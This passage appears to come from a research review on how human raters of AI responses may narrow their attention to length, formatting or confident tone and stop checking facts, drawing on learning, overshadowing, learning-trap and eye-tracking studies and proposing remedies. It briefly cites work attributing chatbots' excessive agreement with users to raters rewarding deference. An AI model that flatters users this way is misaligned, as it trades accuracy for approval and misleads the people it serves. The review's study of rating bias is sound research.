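where d is the difference on that feature and the answer is +1 for A or −1 for B. If a reviewer tells her that B was better, the term in brackets is −1.2. Length falls to 0.38 and accuracy rises to 0.42, so one correction is enough to change which feature leads. If nobody tells her anything, she takes A as the answer, and the term is 0.8. Length rises to 0.58 and accuracy falls to 0.22.

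Over many pairs, in only some of which the longer response is also the more accurate, the weight on length approaches 1 and the weight on accuracy approaches 0. If accuracy had started with the larger weight, the reverse would have happened. So in this model, a rater who gets no feedback narrows their attention to whichever feature already has more weight. The model doesn't show whether real raters treat their own choices as right answers, but studies of repeated choice offer more evidence on this.

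### Sorting without feedback from the start

Bröker's workers first received feedback at least 48 times. Without feedback, people tend to sort by a single dimension, as Ashby, Queller and Berretty reported in 1999 for objects shown one at a time. The tendency is more consistent when the experimenter fixes the number of groups than when people can make as many as they like. Raters choosing between A and B also have a fixed number of options. In a preliminary study, Bröker and colleagues gave workers no feedback. Of the 14 workers analyzed, 10 sorted by the body and only one found the rule based on the appendages.

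The dimension people choose may not be useful. In *The impact of category separation on unsupervised categorization*, Ell and Ashby (2011) showed people groups of items that differed on one dimension but also varied on it within each group. Many people did not even identify that dimension. Good and bad AI responses overlap similarly on most features.

However, people who sort by one dimension may have done so from the start. *Constructing concepts without feedback* distinguishes a preference that people bring to a task from a change they learn during it. If a rater favours length from her first comparison to her last, her attention is narrow throughout but hasn't become narrower. Unlike the people in these experiments, raters also begin with written guidelines that name the features to check. The guidelines might make their attention broad at first, which would leave more room for it to narrow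 later.

### Rare and unreliable verdicts

Gold items and reviews restore some feedback, but perhaps very little. If a rater completes 350 comparisons a week and one in fifty is a gold item, she would get seven verdicts a week. She would need almost seven weeks to get the 48 that Bröker's workers got in about three minutes. Many of the gold items would also teach her little. If the better response is both longer and more accurate, a rater who looks only at length passes, and the result confirms her habit.

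Even an informative verdict may teach a rater only about the features she was attending to. Vartak, Jeurissen and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations*, showed 16 people four icons at a time, two on each side of a screen. On each side, one icon indicated which of two buttons to press. The researchers told participants which side to attend to and kept the same icons on the attended side throughout. After at least 1,024 trials with feedback, participants pressed the right button for 96% of the attended icons. Their accuracy for the ignored icons, which were equally informative, was 48%, about what guessing would produce. By analogy, a rater who no longer checks facts may fail a gold item because of a factual error and learn nothing about accuracy, unless the verdict gives the reason.

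A rater may not read a reviewer's feedback. In *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback*, Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair (2021) analysed six sets of eye-tracking data and found that people increasingly skipped feedback as they went on, but looked at the object for longer after an error. A reviewer's correction should therefore do more than an approval to draw the rater's attention back to a feature she has neglected, though only if she can still see the two responses when the correction arrives.

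Reviewers also make mistakes. In *A Tale of Two Processes*, McColeman, Ancell and Blair (2011) had students classify pictures of alien organisms with three features, one of them irrelevant. After each of 360 trials, a "professor" gave an opinion that was right 100%, 87.5%, 75% or 62.5% of the time, depending on the group. All four groups looked less at the irrelevant feature as training went on, but students with unreliable professors still looked at it more often than those with perfect feedback. The students whose professor was right 87.5% of the time became as accurate as the group with perfect feedback, yet they looked at the irrelevant feature about as often as the groups with worse professors.

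So people can keep looking at a feature that no longer affects their answers. A rater with an erratic reviewer might still read every citation but choose by length, so her gaze would seem broad although her decision weights had narrowed. The students also distrusted good feedback. Those whose professor was always right estimated his accuracy at 72% on average, and students who did badly tended to rate his accuracy lower.

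Verdicts that seem random may have a longer effect. *Effects of Outcome Predictability on Human Learning* (Griffiths and Thorwart, 2017) describes a 2015 experiment in which participants did another allergy task. At first, Mr X ate only vegetables, and participants could predict his stomach reactions from what he ate, but not his skin reactions. He then switched to fruit, and both became predictable. Participants learned which fruits upset his stomach faster than they learned which affected his skin. The fruits were new, so the difference must have come from what participants had learned about the outcomes. Psychologists call this the outcome predictability effect. Two other groups had replicated it by 2017 but had not yet published their results.

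Griffiths and Thorwart offer three explanations. People may become slower to link anything with an outcome that has been unpredictable, the outcome may lose some of its force, or people may simply reason that an outcome which was random before is still random. They simulated the first two with a standard learning equation,

ΔV = α × β × (λ − ΣV)

in which β is a learning rate for the outcome, λ is its force, and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. In the simulations, β or λ fell by 10% after each large surprise, so ten surprises would leave about 35% of the original value. With a lower β, a person learns as much as before but takes longer. With a lower λ, she stops learning sooner, at a weaker association. Raising the stakes should help if λ is the problem.

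Reviewers' early verdicts in an annotation campaign may well look random to raters, since employers revise instructions and few workers fully understand how they are scored. If the outcome predictability effect applies to raters, those who start under these conditions would learn slowly from reviewers even after the reviews become consistent. In the meantime, their own choices would have more influence on what they attend to.

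### Agreement, pay and speed

A rater who earns a bonus for agreement has to predict which response her colleagues will pick. Suppose they pick the longer response in 70% of pairs and the more accurate one in 60%. Length is then the better guide to the bonus, even if every rater privately cares more about accuracy. As raters rely more on length, it predicts agreement even better. This is an inference from the learning models, and the bonus could also have the opposite effect. In a group that checks facts carefully, it would reward checking.

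How much raters are paid may matter less than whether they find out they were right. Vartak and colleagues gave 10 points for a correct answer to some icons and none for others, and people learned both equally fast. They suggest that being correct was rewarding in itself. Cues that people have learned to associate with larger rewards or penalties can hold their attention, so pay may do more to keep a rater's attention on a feature than to direct it there.

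A rater saves time immediately whenever she skips a fact-check, but she rarely learns that skipping it led to an error. Suppose a fact-check takes one minute and corrects her answer in one comparison out of twenty. At 350 comparisons a week, she saves almost six hours by not checking. If one comparison in fifty is a gold item, her employer will catch an error of this kind about once in a thousand comparisons, or once every three weeks. Nobody has measured this trade-off in raters, but explaining it requires no special theory of attention, and a shorter time limit would make it worse.

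The table shows what to expect under four kinds of feedback. "Measured" means researchers found the effect in students or online workers on a similar task, so applying it to raters is always an inference.

| Feedback | Direction of narrowing | Speed of narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Measured: towards the feature people relied on when feedback stopped, in the task used by Bröker and colleagues | Measured: gradual, and still under way 72 trials after the last error in the experiment by Blair, Watson and Meier |
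| Rare gold items | Inferred: towards the rater's existing habit, unless the items often penalise it | Inferred: close to the speed without feedback, with brief reversals after a failed item |
| Frequent review | Measured: towards features that predict the verdict, even when over a third of verdicts were wrong, in the task used by McColeman and colleagues | Measured: within 360 trials, but less complete when verdicts were unreliable |
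| Bonus for agreement | Inferred: towards the features that most other raters use | Inferred: fast if raters see each result at once, slow if the bonus comes as a weekly total |

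## Which response features win attention and which are dropped

Several features of an AI response often point to the same verdict. For example, the response with more correct facts may also be longer, have more headings and sound more confident. When several cues predict the same outcome, how much a person learns about one depends on the others, an effect psychologists call cue competition. Research on this effect suggests which features a rater would come to rely on, although none of the learning experiments used raters or AI responses.

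### Strong cues and weak cues

In a 2006 experiment by Denton and Kruschke, which Le Pelley and colleagues review, students learned which of three responses went with patterns of coloured dots. One group always saw a faint pattern, with few dots, beside a dense one, while the other group saw it beside another faint pattern. The first faint pattern was equally informative for both groups. When it later appeared alone, the first group gave the right response 38% of the time, little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The second group was right 82% of the time.

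This effect is called overshadowing. One explanation comes from the learning equation in Griffiths and Thorwart's simulations, in which each cue gains strength at a rate that depends on the attention it gets, α, until the combined strength of all the cues present reaches λ.

Suppose length and accuracy both predict the approved response every time, but length is easier to notice, with an α of 0.4 against 0.1 for accuracy. Length gains four times as much strength as accuracy on every trial. If λ is 1, length ends at 0.8 and accuracy at 0.2. Accuracy would have reached 0.5 if it had been paired with a feature that was equally hard to notice.

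In this account, the rater stops learning about accuracy because the verdicts no longer surprise her. Attentional theories add that she looks at accuracy less because length draws her attention. A third possibility is that a cue seems unfamiliar without the cue it usually appears with. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, raise this possibility to explain why rats show something like overshadowing after a single trial, before the equation allows any competition between cues.

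Emotional content can also overshadow other features. Zhu, Radulescu and Bennett (2024), in *Emotional Overshadowing*, showed people four flashcards, each with two pictures on the front, and asked them to predict whether the back showed a blue square or a yellow triangle. For each card, one of the two shapes appeared 80% of the time. The picture pairs were pleasant and neutral, unpleasant and neutral, pleasant and unpleasant, and neutral and neutral.

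After seeing each card 30 times, participants estimated how likely each shape was given each picture alone. They formed stronger associations with pleasant and unpleasant pictures than with the neutral pictures beside them. The other two cards showed no reliable effect.

The researchers ran the experiment with 44 people, then repeated it with 168. The effects appeared both times but were small, and in the second experiment they were less than half their original size. The researchers inferred attention from what people learned because they didn't track gaze. If the effect extends to raters, a warm opening line could make a rater learn slightly less about a plainly stated date or dosage in the same response.

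### What a rater learns first

The order in which a rater encounters features could also matter. Suppose that in each of a campaign's first training items, both responses are accurate and the approved one covers more of the question, so the rater learns to pick the more thorough response. Later items introduce factual errors, but always in the less thorough response, so the rater still passes by picking the more thorough one.

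If thoroughness already has a strength of 0.9 when the errors first appear, only 0.1 remains for the two features to share. With the same values of α as before, accuracy ends with a strength of 0.02 instead of 0.2. Psychologists call this blocking, which Leon Kamin demonstrated in rats that had learned to expect a shock after a sound. When he added a light to the sound, they learned little about the light. They learned much more about it if the shock also became stronger when the light first appeared. A training item in which the more thorough response contains the error might surprise the rater in a similar way.

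The equation implies that a rater in this position has only failed to learn about accuracy. Under Mackintosh's theory, she has also learned to ignore it, so she would be slower to learn about it if it later became decisive. Some human evidence supports this theory. In *Selective attention in human associative learning and recognition memory*, people were worse at recognising a blocked cue afterwards, which suggests that they had paid it less attention. *Can We Set Aside Previous Experience in a Familiar Causal Scenario?* also cites evidence that people's attention shifts away from blocked cues.

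*Blocking and Associability Change* (Jones and Haselgrove, 2013) found the opposite in rats. The rats solved a new problem more readily when it depended on the blocked cue than on the cue that had done the blocking. Further experiments suggested that this was because the rats had seen the blocking cue more often. If familiarity has the same effect on raters, they would attend less to features that vary in almost every pair of responses, such as length.

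Teaching raters about accuracy first might not protect their attention to it. Denton and Kruschke also had students learn a faint pattern before a second pattern joined it. When students later saw the second pattern alone, they gave the trained response 22% of the time if it was faint and 70% if it was dense. Although the original pattern still predicted the right response on every trial, students responded correctly to it only 66% of the time if the second pattern had been dense, compared with 96% if it had been faint. Some of this drop may reflect general interference, since students' memory of another early pattern declined about as much. Still, a rater who has learned to check facts could lose some of that habit once responses begin to differ conspicuously in length.

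Blocking is also less dependable than textbooks once suggested. Sosa and Treviño describe 15 failed attempts by Maes and colleagues to reproduce it in rats and mice. Fabian Soto replied that existing theories could explain most of the failures, for example because the two cues differed in how noticeable they were or came through the same sense.

The redundancy effect makes it harder to predict that raters will stop attending to redundant features. Jones and Pearce (2014), in *The fate of redundant cues*, compared two kinds of redundant cue in rats. One sound always accompanied a picture that predicted sugar water by itself. Another sound accompanied two different pictures, only one of which predicted sugar water, so the sound did not help the rats tell the trials apart.

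The equation predicts that, with enough training, the first sound will end with no strength, while the second will keep a little. But the rats responded more to the first. The difference appeared in one of two tests and in the average of the two, and it appeared again in a second experiment with 48 rats. Uengoer, Lotz and Pearce had earlier found the same effect in people who predicted stomach aches from foods.

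The effect doesn't seem to arise just because the first sound was always followed by sugar water and the second only half the time. The human study included a blocked food that led to a stomach ache only some of the time, and people rated it as highly as the food that always did. Theories of attention don't clearly explain the effect either. Under Mackintosh's rule, attention to the blocked cue should fall sharply, because a better predictor always accompanies it. His rule might still fit the results if attention to the other cue fell even further, but Jones and Pearce could not say whether it would. They conclude that the mechanism is unknown.

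Accuracy in the training example is like the first sound, since the accurate response is always the approved one. A friendly greeting that appears equally often in approved and rejected responses is like the second. By analogy, accuracy might keep enough influence to decide between two equally thorough responses, while the greeting loses more. A useful feature overshadowed by a more obvious one may therefore lose less influence than a feature that never helped predict approval.

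### A ranked prediction

The rule for updating decision weights, introduced earlier to show how a rater might learn from her own guesses, can turn these ideas into a rough ranking. Assume for now that she receives verdicts and that all her weights start at zero. The average early change in a feature's weight is then proportional to

s × p × (2q − 1)

where p is the share of pairs that differ on the feature, s is the chance that she notices the difference, and q is the share of those pairs in which the verdict agrees with the feature.

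Suppose responses differ noticeably in length in 80% of pairs, a rater always notices, and the approved response is the longer one in 65% of them. Length scores 1 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Now suppose 5% of pairs contain a false citation, she catches one in five, and the verdict goes against the response with the false citation 95% of the time. False citations score 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.009, so she initially learns about length roughly 27 times as fast. Even if she opened every source, false citations would score only 0.045 because they are so rare, although they predict the verdict much better than length does.

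The table ranks eight features by this reasoning. The numbers in the example are invented, and the ranking is an inference.

| Expected rank | Feature | What it takes to notice | How often pairs are likely to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Length | A glance | Almost always |
| 2 | Layout | A glance | Often |
| 3 | Confident tone | Reading a few sentences | Often |
| 4 | Warmth | Reading a few sentences | Often |
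| 5 | Factual error | Prior knowledge or a lookup | Sometimes |
| 6 | Omission | Comparing the response with the request | Sometimes, but length may mask it |
| 7 | False citation | Opening the source | Rarely |
| 8 | Subtle safety problem | Expertise and careful reading | Very rarely |

Which features get the most attention would depend on the work. Factual errors could get more attention in a campaign full of medical questions, where they may be common and a doctor could spot some of them at a glance. An employer could also draw more attention to safety problems by heavily penalizing raters who miss one, since people attend more to cues with large consequences.

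### Which features predict people's choices

Researchers can compare this ranking with the features that predict people's choices in existing datasets. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents WIMHF, a method that finds such features without a predefined list. It converts both responses in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their content, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then breaks the result into 32 recurring kinds of difference, about four of which apply to any one pair. A language model describes each kind in words, and a regression estimates how strongly each one predicts which response people chose when length is held constant.

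Across several datasets, people consistently preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. On Arena, a website where volunteers write prompts and compare answers from anonymous chatbots, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points. The responses differed in this formatting in 45% of pairs. In another dataset, Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the predicted chance of winning by 48 points.

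However, layout and length are hard to separate because long answers tend to contain more formatting. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Arena. Before any adjustment for other features, answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 27% higher odds of winning. The difference fell to 19% after they accounted for other formatting, and to 11% after they also accounted for length and language.

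The results also favour a feature that voters can notice only by reading. More varied vocabulary was associated with 17% higher odds of winning. When people voted after a single exchange with the chatbots, bold text and varied vocabulary were each associated with about 16% higher odds. After longer conversations, the increase was only 3% for bold text but 14% for vocabulary. People who engage with responses for longer may rely less on layout. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may have differed in other ways.

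Neither study measured accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their method is unlikely to detect correctness. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed about 115,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 and did measure accuracy, using an AI model to score each response from 0 to 10.

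Accuracy had the largest effect of any feature, although the ranking suggests otherwise. When two responses were otherwise alike, one with an accuracy score of 7 beat one with a score of 3 in 73% of votes. But a response with a perfect score beat one with a score of 7 only 57% of the time, while a response one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time.

The estimates also imply that one standard deviation of extra length outweighs a drop in accuracy from 10 to 7. The drop lowers a response's score in the choice formula by 0.29 and the extra length raises it by 0.39, so the longer, less accurate response would win about 52% of the time. A drop from 10 to 3 lowers the score by 1.3, and the response would need to be more than three standard deviations longer to make up for it. Perhaps voters notice glaring errors without looking anything up but don't check for small ones.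 The AI model's scoring mistakes could also make small differences in accuracy seem less important than they were.

Accuracy mattered less to raters on prompts where they tended to favor long, heavily formatted answers, as overshadowing would predict. But accuracy may have been less important for these prompts to begin with.

The clearest sign that one feature can mask another comes from research on confident tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo in which raters missed more factual errors in assertive responses, whether the researchers made the responses more assertive or measured how assertive they already were. This result resembles overshadowing, but it shows only what raters noticed at the time, not that they had learned to stop checking.

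People reward confidence in some datasets and penalize it in others. In HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset about helpful and harmless responses, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 14 points. On Reddit, a definitive answer raised that chance by 8 points. But in PRISM, where many conversations were about contested subjects such as abortion, asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8 points.

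The evidence on warmth and agreement is also mixed. Reddit users favored encouragement and personal anecdotes, and Community Alignment's raters favored optimistic framing, but PRISM's raters disliked an informal tone. Reddit users also preferred responses that took a critical stance, while Community Alignment's raters marked them down. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) attributes chatbots' excessive agreement with users mainly to raters who reward deference over accuracy, but it takes this explanation from earlier work and tests the chatbots, not the raters.

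A list of references is easy to see but takes time to check. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people prefer responses with more diverse citations, and AI judges prefer them even more strongly. The AI judges could not open the sources, so using such a judge to audit raters could reinforce a preference for responses that merely look well sourced.

Rare features can have large effects too. Only 16% of Arena pairs differed in whether a response refused the request, but a refusal lowered the predicted chance of winning by 31 points. Refusals are easy to notice, and users presumably disliked them before their first vote. The ranking concerns what raters would learn from verdicts during a campaign, so it can miss strong preferences they already had.

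### Bias without drift

A steady preference for longer responses is a bias, not drift. Suppose one rater gives length and accuracy a weight of 0.4 each throughout a campaign. Another starts with 0.2 on length and 0.6 on accuracy, and gradually shifts to 0.6 on length and 0.2 on accuracy. Their average weights over the campaign are the same, but only the second rater's attention has narrowed.

The studies of people's choices can't distinguish these two raters. Compar:IA's public data has no user identifiers, and Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as independent. Movva and colleagues could identify individual raters in Community Alignment, and estimated that 18% of them preferred paragraphs to lists, against the general trend. But they did not compare each rater's early choices with their later ones.

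An existing bias could still affect how a rater's attention narrows, because in the model of learning from one's own choices, the feature that starts with more weight has an advantage. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of Arena users give no weight to accuracy as the AI model judged it. If a rater started out like these users and received no corrections, their attention would narrow towards some other feature, such as length.

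## How lasting learned inattention is, and what reverses it

Experiments on learning suggest that raters who have stopped checking facts could be slow to start again, even if their employer sends them new guidelines that put accuracy first. People take longer to learn a task when a previously useless kind of cue becomes the useful one. This happens with coloured shapes and, as Buckley, Smith and Haselgrove found in *Shape Shifting* (2013), with landmarks in a virtual arena. The psychologist Vladimir Sloutsky, interviewed for Neuroscience News' *Young Kids Avoid One Learning Trap That Often Snares Adults*, calls the problem "learned inattention". Adults in his experiment missed features that became important partway through because they had learned to ignore them.

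But those participants had to discover the change for themselves, whereas the employer's raters have it in writing.

### What instructions can change

*Attentional mechanisms in learned predictiveness* (Mitchell, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) tested whether instructions alone can redirect attention. Participants learned which seeds grew into which trees, though only some of the seeds were informative. Before a second phase with new outcomes, the researchers told one group that the same seeds would probably stay informative and the other group that they probably wouldn't. In fact, all the seeds now predicted the outcomes equally well. The second group looked longer at the formerly uninformative seeds and learned more about them. This completely reversed the usual bias toward previously informative seeds, and the researchers found no sign that an automatic bias remained.

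Later experiments found weaker effects. Shone and Livesey (2013), in *Automatic and Instructed Attention in Learned Predictiveness*, gave 48 students the allergy task. Students told that a new patient was allergic to different foods learned equally well about the formerly useful and formerly useless ones, so the instruction cancelled the bias without reversing it. Their old habit may have weakened the instruction's effect. Or they may have had to identify the food they remembered as useful before they could tell which one to attend to instead.

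In a second experiment, Shone and Livesey told students which four foods made the new patient ill. Two had been informative for the first patient and two had not. The students still learned more about the named foods that had been informative, but among the foods they could disregard, they learned less about the formerly informative ones. Shone and Livesey suggest that experience with a useful cue makes it easier both to attend to and to ignore. If that applies to raters, "don't reward length" might be easier to follow than "check the facts", at least for a rater who has long relied on length and neglected facts. However, the analysis included only 19 students.

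Don and Livesey also found in 2015 that some bias towards the formerly useful cues persisted despite contrary instructions. Le Pelley and colleagues caution that the same result would appear if a few participants had ignored the instructions.

### The first quarter of a second

Mitchell and colleagues totalled the time people spent looking at each cue over 1.25 seconds, which could hide a brief bias towards the old cues. Cobos, Vadillo and colleagues (2018) tested for such a bias in *Learned predictiveness acquired through experience prevails over the influence of conflicting verbal instructions*. Students sorted pairs of coloured figures, and one figure in each pair predicted the right category. After 192 trials, the researchers told them that only four named figures would matter from then on. One of these had been predictive, one had been useless, and two were new. As in Mitchell and colleagues'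 study, every figure in the second phase actually predicted equally well.

On most trials a small white square also appeared on one of the two figures, and students pressed a key to show which side it was on. As in the earlier experiment with a triangle, a faster response was a sign of attention. When the square came 250 milliseconds after the figures, students were faster if it landed on the formerly predictive figure, and the instructions made no detectable difference. The data favoured no effect of instructions over some effect by almost nine to one. Among students who saw the square after 1,000 milliseconds, the bias was absent. (The difference between the two delays was clear in the first phase but just missed statistical significance in the second.)

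The instructions did affect the students. With pairs of new figures, they responded faster when the square landed on the named one. They also learned more about named figures than about unnamed ones, but their earlier experience had a larger effect. They learned more about a formerly predictive figure that was now supposed to be irrelevant than about a formerly useless one that was now supposed to matter.

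The rapid bias may be automatic, but Cobos and colleagues could not rule out that it was deliberate. Students might have chosen to start sorting the pair before the square appeared, and by 1,000 milliseconds they might have finished and looked back to the centre. However, an earlier study found the bias even when the sorting and the reaction test were entirely separate. Experiments on the attentional blink, in which people watching a rapid stream of letters often miss the second of two targets if it comes 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, also suggest that the bias is automatic. In a 2009 study by Livesey, Harris and Harris, which Le Pelley and colleagues review, people were better at catching letters that had earlier predicted which button to press, even though their task was to catch every target and they had nothing to gain by favouring some.

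Such a brief pull on attention may not matter much for a rater, because a five-minute task leaves plenty of time to correct a first glance at the longer response. Opening a source to check a citation is a decision, so instructions should influence it more than they would a reflex. Rapid capture would matter most for raters who decide at a glance, either because the time limit is short or because their first impression already feels like an answer.

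### The same feature in a different setting

People can also learn to attend to a cue in one setting and ignore it in another. Suppose apples from one grocery always predict a patient's reaction and bananas don't predict it, while at a second grocery the reverse is true. Several experiments reviewed by Le Pelley and colleagues have this design. When new reactions are introduced, people learn faster about apples in the first grocery and about bananas in the second.

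A rater could check every claim on a medical project and almost none on a creative-writing project, and the look of the interface could be enough to bring back either habit. She might therefore drop an old habit when she moves to a project that looks different enough, but keep it if the new project looks the same.

Le Pelley, Oakeshott and colleagues (2005) found in *The Outcome Specificity of Learned Predictiveness Effects* that what people had learned about a cue's usefulness carried over to a new outcome of the same emotional kind, but not to one of a different kind. By loose analogy, habits a rater formed to avoid penalties might carry over less well to a project that pays bonuses.

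### Learning traps

Even when the guidelines stay the same, a rater may be wrong about which features matter, and more experience sometimes can't correct her. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, describe "learning traps", false beliefs that survive extensive experience because they determine what evidence a person collects.

Their experiments and several later ones use versions of the same game. A player sees cartoon bees that differ in legs, wings and body pattern, and decides whether to harvest honey from each. Harvesting from a friendly bee earns 1 point, and harvesting from a dangerous one loses 3. Suppose only bees with two legs and a dotted body are dangerous. A player who gets stung early might conclude that all two-legged bees are dangerous, and avoid them from then on. She never gets stung again, so the rule seems to work. But she also avoids striped two-legged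 bees, and she never finds out they are harmless because the game gives no feedback on bees she avoids. In a round of 16 bees, with four of each combination of legs and body pattern, she earns 8 points instead of a possible 12.

*Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps* (Liu, Newell and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the missing feedback matters. When players learned only about the bees they approached, 21% ended up using a one-feature rule and 48% found the correct one. When the game gave feedback on every bee, the figures were 5% and 72%. *The role of attentional processes in the emergence and prevention of learning traps* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tracked players' eye movements and found that those in the trap had narrowed their gaze to a single feature.

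More practice rarely frees people from a learning trap. *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning* (Hayes, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which fewer than 5% of trapped players escaped, despite many more chances to learn. Rich and Gureckis tried giving each bee unique features, making outcomes partly random and hiding some of the features. None of these changes made the trap less common, and some made it harder to learn anything at all.

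A rater who has stopped checking facts may be in a similar position. Suppose one claim in a hundred is false. A rater who looks up 200 claims has a 13% chance of finding no errors, and she could reasonably conclude that lookups waste her time. Once she stops, she won't find out that she was unlucky, or notice if the next version of the AI model makes up far more claims.

The comparison is inexact. A trapped player can see the bee's body pattern at any time, and she would learn from a single harvest that she was wrong. A rater has to spend a minute on each lookup and may need dozens before she finds an error, which makes her trap harder to leave. Unlike the bee players, though, she knows from her guidelines that accuracy matters, and she may have a reviewer who catches her mistakes.

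### Remedies and their costs

The value of each of the following remedies in an annotation campaign is an inference.

Written reminders are easy to provide, and there is good evidence that instructions can redirect deliberate attention. They probably work best when they are specific. According to Cobos and colleagues, Don and Livesey found that naming the cues that would matter influenced learning at least as much as a general statement that things had changed. "Open every cited source" may therefore do more than "remember that accuracy is important". A single announcement may not be enough, because the students in the coloured-figures experiment remembered the instructions less clearly where they contradicted experience. Raters may be most likely to forget the guidelines that go against their habits, which is a reason to show the reminder beside each comparison. These experiments also don't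 show how long a reminder's effect lasts. The second phase of the coloured-figures experiment had only 96 trials, and a rater would finish that many comparisons in about two days.

A list of things to check can also reduce attention to what it leaves out. Every figure in the second phase was equally informative, but students learned less about those the researchers hadn't named. Guidelines that name five criteria could likewise draw raters away from a sixth that nobody thought to include, such as whether the response flatters the user.

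Scoring one criterion at a time is a stronger version of the reminder. If attention follows the response a task requires, as Eatherington and Haselgrove propose, a rater who must give a separate verdict on accuracy should attend to accuracy more than one who only picks a winner. This is plausible, but their finding is about letters and key presses, which are very different from judging AI responses. The rater could also pick a winner by length and then fill in an accuracy score to match. If separate scores add three minutes to a five-minute comparison, a rater completes about 220 comparisons a week instead of 350. The form also makes the problem with lists worse, because a fault that has no box may not be recorded.

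Employers can also choose which examples a rater sees first. Liu and colleagues varied the order of the first 24 bees in their game. In one order, players met a dangerous bee before they had seen every kind of safe one, so a single feature seemed to explain everything. At the end of the game, 72 or more trials later, 43% of these players were using a one-feature rule. That figure was 29% when players saw every kind of safe bee first, and 21% when the order was random. Showing every kind of safe bee first did lead slightly more players to the correct rule than random order did, 54% against 48%. The evidence is therefore stronger for avoiding a misleading start than for using any particular order.

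For raters, a misleading start would be a training set in which the longer response always wins. The longer response should win about half the time, so that length doesn't predict the verdict and the rater has to look at something else. If the longer response always lost, length would predict the verdict just as well. Each training item should also come with the right answer and the reason for it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the order of the bees made little difference when players got feedback on every bee.

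Making the usual features less conspicuous might also help. Watson and colleagues found that changing how noticeable the bees' features were affected how many people fell into the trap, though Hayes and colleagues describe the success in preventing traps as modest. An employer that wants a judgement on accuracy could show both responses as plain text, but raters would then be unable to judge layout.

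For raters who are already in a trap, the most promising result comes from Hayes and colleagues. They let players watch 32 decisions by another player without seeing the outcomes. Of the trapped players who watched someone use the correct rule, nearly 40% adopted it. Watching someone rely on a different wrong feature also helped. About 30% of those players found the correct rule, presumably because they saw someone harvest bees they had been avoiding and tried it themselves. Of the trapped players who watched someone use the same rule they were using, 93% kept it.

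An employer could copy this by showing raters how a careful colleague judged a batch of pairs. But the players could test what they had seen and earn points immediately, while a rater who starts checking facts again gets no such confirmation unless a reviewer gives it. Example judgements can also spread bad habits. Of the players who had no clear rule, almost half adopted a one-feature rule after watching someone use one. And if raters imitate the example, their labels are no longer independent opinions.

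The case for rotating raters between tasks is weaker. If attention depends on the setting, a rater who spends one day a week on a fact-checking project may learn to check facts only on that project. Rotation would be more likely to work if raters sometimes compared whole responses and sometimes only looked for errors, within the same project and interface. Frequent task changes also keep raters from developing the skill that comes from doing one thing for a long time.

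A break such as a long weekend may refresh a tired rater, but it is unlikely to erase a habit that took weeks to form, because learned value can affect attention for months.

Fresh raters have no habits from the campaign, but they can form them quickly. In Hayes and colleagues' first experiment, 32% of players were using a one-feature rule after 64 trials. New raters also lack the experience to spot subtle faults, and they may value different things from the people they replace. The choice of raters can change the verdicts considerably. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters from existing data, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

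Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers repeat items across sessions and give less weight to raters whose answers vary without good reason. That could remove raters who choose at random, but it wouldn't catch narrowing. As they point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can be perfectly consistent. A rater who always picks the longer response can be, too. To catch such raters, an employer would need probe pairs, which are planted comparisons in which the responses differ only in chosen features.

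## What studies of repeated choice show about narrowing

In most of the learning experiments, the researchers decided beforehand which feature gave the right answer. Raters often compare responses that have no agreed right answer, which is closer to the conjoint studies long used in market research. In a conjoint study, people choose repeatedly between products described by the same few attributes, such as brand and price, usually without feedback. The researcher uses the choices to estimate how much each attribute counts for each person, and one would estimate a rater's decision weights the same way. The participants in these studies chose between yoghurts, laptops, sums of money or kidney patients, so applying the results to raters of AI responses is an inference.

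### Where people look as they repeat a choice

Meißner, Musalem and Huber (2016), in *Eye tracking reveals processes that enable conjoint choices to become increasingly efficient*, report three eye-tracking studies in which people chose faster and more accurately with practice. They also looked increasingly at the options that seemed promising and at the important attributes, those most likely to change or confirm the decision. Both shifts were associated with greater speed and reliability. Only the shift towards important attributes resembles narrowing, because a rater who favoured promising options would read one response closely and skim the other, but might still check everything in the one she read.

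People can also look at less without changing how they decide. In *Components of Effort for Repeated Tasks*, Musalem, Montoya and colleagues told participants to compare options on one attribute at a time, in a fixed order of priority, and identified four attentional processes that made participants more efficient and more accurate at this strategy. So a rater whose eyes move less in her second month may be using the same strategy with fewer unnecessary glances.

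In *Learning affects top down and bottom up modulation of eye movements*, Orquin, Bagger and Mueller Loose (2013) compared gaze directly with decision weights. Their 68 participants made 48 choices, each time picking one of four fruit yoghurts or buying none. The yoghurts differed in flavour, price, fat content, brand, and whether they carried an organic label or a health claim. Some participants saw this information in a table of words, some in a table of pictures, and some on realistic product images.

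Participants began by looking at about half of the information in the tables and less than 40% of it on the product images. These shares fell as they made more choices, and people increasingly focused on the attributes that mattered to them. For each of the 48 choices, the researchers calculated the correlation between an attribute's importance to a person and the chance that the person looked at it. This correlation rose over the experiment, and the trend was very unlikely to be due to chance (t = 6.21). Layout also affected where people looked. Its influence seemed to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant.

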